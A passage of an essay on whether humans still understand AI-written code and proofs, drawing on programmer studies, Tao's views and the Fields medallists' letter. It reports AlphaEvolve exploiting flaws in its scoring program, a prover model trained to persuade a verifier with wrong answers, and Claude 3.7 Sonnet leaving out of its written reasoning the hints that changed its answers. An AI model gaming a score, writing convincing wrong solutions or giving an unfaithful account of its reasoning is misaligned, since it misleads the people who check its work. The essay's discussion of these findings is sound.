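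The developers with the assistant scored about 50% on the quiz, while the others scored 65% to 67% (the published figures differ slightly). Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without the assistant had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them what to look for.

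Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways in which people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
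| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no assistant. So using AI doesn't necessarily prevent people from learning. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

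### Finding errors in one's own code

The quiz was about a library, not the programs people had just produced. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this more directly with 35 students, academics and professional developers. They used three small tasks, such as calculating invoices for different types of customer. Each person wrote one program alone and one with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, using a ready-made solution for the third, and asked the person to find them.

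| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per error found, adjusted | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People understood the code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than unfamiliar code. For these small programs, using AI saved them about ten minutes of programming and added only about half a minute when they looked for errors. However, they missed more errors, which could be expensive in a real system.

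Part of the difference is memory. People said they had recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code written with AI. Memory fades, so the advantage of having written a program may shrink over the following months, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Extending a program that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied a harder kind of understanding. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own code and then added new features, such as a reset button, without the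 agent.

People who used the agent built the first version faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on the questions. They were only slightly better than the others at adding features, despite starting from better programs, and they did worse after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version. People seem to find it easier to extend an idea they understand, in programming as in mathematics.

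In the same study, students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while those who accepted them automatically averaged 62%. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, they understood their programs less well than the average student who used the chatbot. Reading a change before accepting it doesn't seem to replace writing it, at least for students in a session of about two hours.

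People tended to understand programs better when the programs were shorter and when they had fewer comments. The result for comments is surprising, since programmers write them to help readers. Perhaps long comments distract people, or perhaps the agent wrote more comments for complicated code.

The evidence is less negative for work on existing programs. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025) found that GitHub's assistant Copilot improved students' performance without significantly changing their understanding. Perhaps Copilot's users had less of an advantage to lose because nobody in the study had written the existing code. Students who understood the code better looked back far more often at what they had just written. Oertel and colleagues mention another small study, of 21 people, that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

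### What tests and specifications miss

If a program passes good tests, people may not need to understand it to trust it. AlphaDev's sorting routine shows why the tests must be good. Programmers who examined the version printed in the AlphaDev paper noticed that it turned 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2, because it skipped a necessary copy when the two values it compared were equal. This may have been only a misprint, but tests on the six orders of 1, 2 and 3 would have missed it because none of them contains equal numbers.

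Three numbers can be ordered in 13 patterns: six with no equal numbers, six with one equal pair and one with all three equal. The printed version fails on only one of them. A routine that only compares and moves numbers treats 2, 1, 1 exactly like 900, 7, 7, so passing one test for each pattern proves that it is correct. Few programs are this simple. Even one that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, far too many to test.

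A *formal specification* states exactly what a program must do for every input, and a proof can then show that the program does it. As with the statement of a theorem in Lean, someone still has to get the specification right. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns 0, 0, 0 satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Real specifications can be long. The one for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers verified in 2009, has almost 5,000 lines, and the program itself has about 8,700.

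Machines that optimise for a score are good at finding loopholes in the scoring. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited flaws in the program that scored its answers. The researchers had to understand the problem well enough to recognise a false success and fix the scoring.

Tests and specifications can therefore replace much of the checking, but not the understanding people need to decide what a program should do. They also don't tell a programmer how to change the program. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, the programs written with AI had passed the same tests as the others, yet people found fewer of the errors later planted in them. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done", and called it a problem for their future self.

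### Superhuman code or merely abundant code?

The experiments with programmers used code that people could have written. A student could finish most of the tasks within an hour, and the AI models were much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Stronger models might write clearer programs, or people might check those programs less because they fail less often. The experiments provide good evidence that people understand a program less well if they didn't write it, but almost none about programs that only a machine could write.

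AlphaDev's routines and AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule are better evidence on that point, and they support the optimistic view. Each improved on what experts had been using, and each has an explanation that a programmer can learn quickly. But they are very short. A programmer would find it much harder to understand why AlphaDev left out an instruction if the change were unexplained and buried in a hundred thousand lines of code full of similar tricks.

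In a test that comes closer to this, Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic reported the speed, but not how well its engineers understood the faster versions. To find out, researchers could plant errors in them and ask experts to find the errors and then adapt the code to a different model. If the experts did as well as they do with unfamiliar code of the same length written by people, Claude's methods would probably not be the main obstacle to understanding the code.

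## Does understanding survive if machines do both the proving and the explaining?

Programmers and mathematicians can already ask a machine to explain the code or proofs it wrote. AI systems helped write most of the readable accounts of the Riemann proof. As machines get better at explaining, people may understand far more mathematics than they could have found themselves, or they may come to depend on explanations they can't judge.

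### What happens to a proof after someone finds it

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides the work on a mathematical problem into five stages:

1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. A person or a program verifies it.
3. The authors explain it so that other mathematicians can understand it.
4. A journal publishes it, and other mathematicians accept it and begin to use it.
5. Mathematicians work it into the standard theory. They state it in its natural generality, replace the first proof with a better one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students.

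Mathematicians used to name only the first stage, solving problems, as a goal. Tao thinks this did little harm, because people who solved a hard problem often developed new techniques along the way, which others then explained and taught. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of overall progress. He expects it to become a poor measure now that AI companies aim directly to raise that number.

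Machines speed up generating and verifying proofs more than they speed up the later stages, so Tao expects proofs to pile up. By August 2026, websites that collect open problems already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many, no expert had offered to vouch for the argument, and some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to. Scientific American reports that journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

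Tao considers the fifth stage the most valuable and the hardest to speed up, since it requires broad agreement among people. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, agrees that AI can't speed up a discussion, but thinks AI can shorten the time each mathematician needs to learn enough to join in.

### Proofs that are too smooth

Tao finds the grammar and formatting of machine-written mathematics almost flawless. But he and Henry Yuen both think it often dwells on trivial steps and passes quickly over the new ones. It also often lacks an overview to help readers decide whether the argument is worth their time. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a specialist in the Navier–Stokes equations, told the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that OpenAI's paper on them was obscure and left out how the model had reached its result.

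Tao expects machines to write better, but he thinks a proof can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an apology, a change of notation or an unusually careful lemma. These show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

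People have written proofs that are too smooth as well. In 1990 Don Zagier proved in one sentence that every prime $p$ that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is a sum of two squares. He considered the solutions of

$$x^2+4yz=p$$

in positive whole numbers. For $p=13$ there are three: $(3,1,1)$, $(1,3,1)$ and $(1,1,3)$. Swapping $y$ and $z$ turns the second into the third and leaves the first alone. Whenever the number of solutions is odd, the swap must leave at least one of them unchanged. That solution has $y=z$, so $p=x^2+(2y)^2$. Here it gives $13=3^2+2^2$.

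The difficulty is to show that the number of solutions is always odd. Zagier gave a rule, with three cases, that pairs off all the solutions except one. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the rule, but his sentence doesn't explain where it comes from. Other mathematicians later explained it with a picture. Draw a square of side $x$ and put four $y$-by-$z$ rectangles round it like the sails of a windmill. These are the windmills for $(3,1,1)$ and $(1,3,1)$, with `#` for the central square:

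```
 . a . . .        . a . . .
 . # # # b        . a b b b
 . # # # .        . a # c .
 d # # # .        d d d c .
 . . . c .        . . . c .
```

They have the same outline, and Zagier's rule pairs solutions whose windmills share an outline. A solution has no partner only if $x=y$. Then $p=x(x+4z)$, and since $p$ is prime, $x$ must be 1, so there is exactly one such solution.

A reader can follow Zagier's sentence without the picture, but would probably struggle to rebuild the three cases from memory.

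### Can machines learn to be clear?

To train a model to write clearly, researchers need a way to score clarity. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested one on school-level word problems. They had found that rewarding a strong model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to judge. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions as when judging less heavily optimised ones.

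They therefore trained the strong model, the prover, together with a much weaker one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the process repeated.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although no person had taken part in the training. But people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. The same training method could produce clear solutions or convincing wrong ones, depending on what the researchers rewarded.

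Researchers later found a similar tradeoff. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained to give correct answers had begun to mix languages in its reasoning. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance. Readable reasoning can also be misleading. In another experiment that year, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

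There has been more progress with proofs, which a reader can judge without knowing how the model found them. In the second round of First Proof, a test designed by mathematicians, experts refereed machine solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. Tao reports that for seven of the ten, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. Publicly available models could therefore sometimes write acceptable papers by mid-2026, but a referee can accept a paper that does little to help readers understand its main idea.

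The prover–verifier experiment tested only whether people could tell if a solution was right. A measure of understanding would have to be more demanding. For example, researchers could give readers an explanation, take it away, and ask them to rebuild the proof or solve a related problem. This would be slow and expensive with human readers. A weaker model could stand in for them, but a model that can keep track of a hundred definitions at once might do well with a text that would overwhelm a person.

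### Telling a faithful account from a plausible one

Suppose a machine proves that $p^2-1$ is a multiple of 24 for every prime $p$ greater than 3 and adds a summary: "This works because a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself." The theorem is true (for instance, $7^2-1=48$), and the summary sounds reasonable.

The proof starts from $p^2-1=(p-1)(p+1)$. Since $p$ is odd, these factors are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. One of the three numbers $p-1$, $p$ and $p+1$ is a multiple of 3, and it isn't $p$. So the product is also a multiple of 3, and therefore of 24. The argument needs only that neither 2 nor 3 divides $p$, so it also works for 25, which isn't prime ($25^2-1=624=26\cdot24$). Someone who had read only the summary would think the theorem was about primes and wouldn't expect it to hold for 25.

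A reader can settle the matter here by reading the proof, but few people can read hundreds of pages of specialised mathematics. Even Alpöge was relying partly on Claude's summary when he released the Riemann proof.

The usual signs that an author is reliable are also less helpful when the author is a machine. In Howlett (2026), *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes models that overstate a result from the literature or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, who helped run First Proof, adds that they make mistakes no human who knew the vocabulary would make. An expert can often still catch these mistakes. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) says he has AI explain papers to him and questions it repeatedly, because a plausible answer may not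 address the central difficulty. But he has worked on such problems for decades, and a beginner might not know what to ask.

Readers can still check an explanation in several ways. The easiest is to try it on a case it wasn't written for, as with 25. If there is a Lean proof, a reader can also change its assumptions. In the example, the reader would replace "$p$ is prime" with "neither 2 nor 3 divides $p$" and run the kernel again. If the rest of the proof still works, the summary gave the wrong reason. Naskręcki's atlas makes this kind of test easier for the Riemann proof, because it links the steps of the explanation to the code.

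A Lean proof helps only if its statement has the intended meaning. Collas describes a project in which people discovered that the theorem they had proved in Lean was not the one they meant. This happened because Lean gives functions an arbitrary value where they would normally be undefined. For example, Lean's library defines $1/0$ as 0, so one can prove in Lean that some number $x$ satisfies $1/x=0$. Collas therefore recommends asking who wrote the formal statement, and whether they fixed it before the machine started. If one system wrote both the statement and the proof, passing the kernel's check shows mainly that the two are consistent.

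Readers can also ask a second AI system to look for mistakes, which worked well with Masullo's flawed manuscript. The check is less reassuring if both systems learned from the same texts, because they may make the same mistakes.

The most demanding check is to have a person explain the result and answer questions. Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified it. Someone could rehearse a talk that a machine had written, but preparing for an hour of questions from specialists would be harder. Collas describes a model's published account of its reasoning as "a record of a path, not a partner on it", and wants companies to name someone mathematicians can question about each result.

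### What would people lose?

De Toffoli and Duede would not call the machine's argument for the Riemann hypothesis a proof. They value proofs partly because, in principle, anyone can go through an intelligible one alone, without taking someone else's word for the theorem. This is a weak objection to formal proofs, since anyone can also run a kernel without the company's permission. They then have to trust the software, but De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already trust each other for results outside their own subjects. Their stronger point is that mathematicians can share the ideas in an intelligible proof and use them to develop the subject.

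Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made understanding central to their letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. More than 7,000 people signed the letter within a week. One of the medallists, Peter Scholze, generally avoids reading AI-generated text, according to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

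Klainerman gives an example of a result that mattered less than the understanding that followed. The quadratic formula solves any equation of degree two, and similar formulas exist for degrees three and four. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists for degree five. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Galois's theory changed the whole of algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof.

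The example also suggests that a proof with little insight need not do lasting harm, because someone can improve on it later. Litt, who takes this hopeful view, imagines a library in which superintelligent machines have already written down every possible proof. Mathematicians there could never prove anything new, but he thinks they would be excited and start reading. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he told Howlett, because the job is to try to understand things.

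Litt doesn't think this will happen automatically. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), he imagines, as a warning rather than a prediction, a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though machines are far better at mathematics than people. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he blames such an outcome on how institutions are designed and argues that people can deepen their understanding even as new mathematics depends on it less.

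### Truth and usefulness without readers

A theorem is true, and people can use it, even if nobody understands its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number $n$ is prime, which was certain to be right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, the test only needs to be run with the whole numbers up to $2(\ln n)^2$. For a 100-digit number, that is at most about 106,000 runs. Alpöge's proof removed the assumption, and a programmer can rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis holds. The practical gain is small, since people already had other reliable tests, but people can now use any theorem that began with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" in the same way.

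This reply is correct, and the medallists can accept it, because they are arguing about the purpose of mathematical research, on which mathematicians differ. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, as someone who most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. He might therefore be unhappy working in Litt's library.

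Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of understanding and proof have changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret machine proofs in the same way.

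Some uses of mathematics depend on readers, at least for now. Klainerman points out that physicists and engineers mostly use the concepts, equations and methods of mathematics, and rarely its proofs. Somebody has to develop those concepts and decide which questions matter. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem of his that was straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state.

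Machines may learn to explain results too. Progress in mathematics might then no longer depend on people understanding it, and their main reason to try would be that they want to. That may be enough for mathematicians, but it may not persuade the governments and universities that pay them. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators, when they could ask what they want to happen.

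### Where will future experts come from?

The checks on machine explanations depend on people who know what to ask. Until now, such people have learned largely by trying to prove things. Gowers remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes and took differences, then differences of the differences, and so on:

```
1   8   27   64   125
  7   19   37   61
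    12   18   24
       6    6
```

He found that the differences always become constant, at 6 for cubes and at $n!$, or $1\times2\times\cdots\times n$, for $n$th powers. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when he later learned about difference sequences at school or university, he understood them much better than he would have without those hours of play.

Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told the Korean news site inews24 that AI is a strong temptation for students, who need to get stuck on exercises and find their own way out. Students who use it get one ready answer and miss the chance to see that a problem can have several. Klainerman also worries about doctoral students, who traditionally begin by understanding and extending other people's work. AI can now do much of this for them, so they may get results without learning to work independently.

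Collas borrows the term "absorptive capacity" from economists, who mean by it the ability to use knowledge that others have produced. Like them, he thinks people acquire it only by doing research themselves. If that's right, a community that stops doing research will eventually be unable to read what machines write, however freely the companies share it.

But research can be good training even when the result is already known. Students already learn Galois theory by proving things Galois knew, and a student can work on a problem a machine has solved as long as she doesn't look up the answer. Machine proofs may even provide good exercises. The theorist who couldn't follow ChatGPT's seven-page proof learned enough from trying to find a two-page one himself.

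AI can also help students who want to learn. Collas thinks a doctoral student can now test an idea in an afternoon instead of months, and so find out much sooner if she has asked the wrong question. The programmers who asked their assistant only about concepts still learned the new library.

The harder problem may be motivation. Students spend years on difficult problems partly because they hope to be the first to solve one, and universities hire mathematicians largely for the papers they publish. If machines can produce those papers, students have less reason to work through difficult problems themselves. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that universities rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring to train and hire mathematicians. Tao would restrict AI quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians, because the aim isn't to produce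 correct homework.

Nobody has yet tested whether this would work. A useful experiment would be to teach the same theory to two groups of graduate students. One group would prove the main lemmas themselves, and the other would spend the same time reading a machine's explanations and asking the machine questions. Some months later, both groups would try to find the flaw in a plausible but false account of a new proof.

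How quickly people simplified some of the machine results of 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because mathematicians such as Tao, Tsimerman and Goldston became experts before machines could do research. Most students who started a doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish around 2031, and we won't begin to know until then whether they can simplify machine results too.
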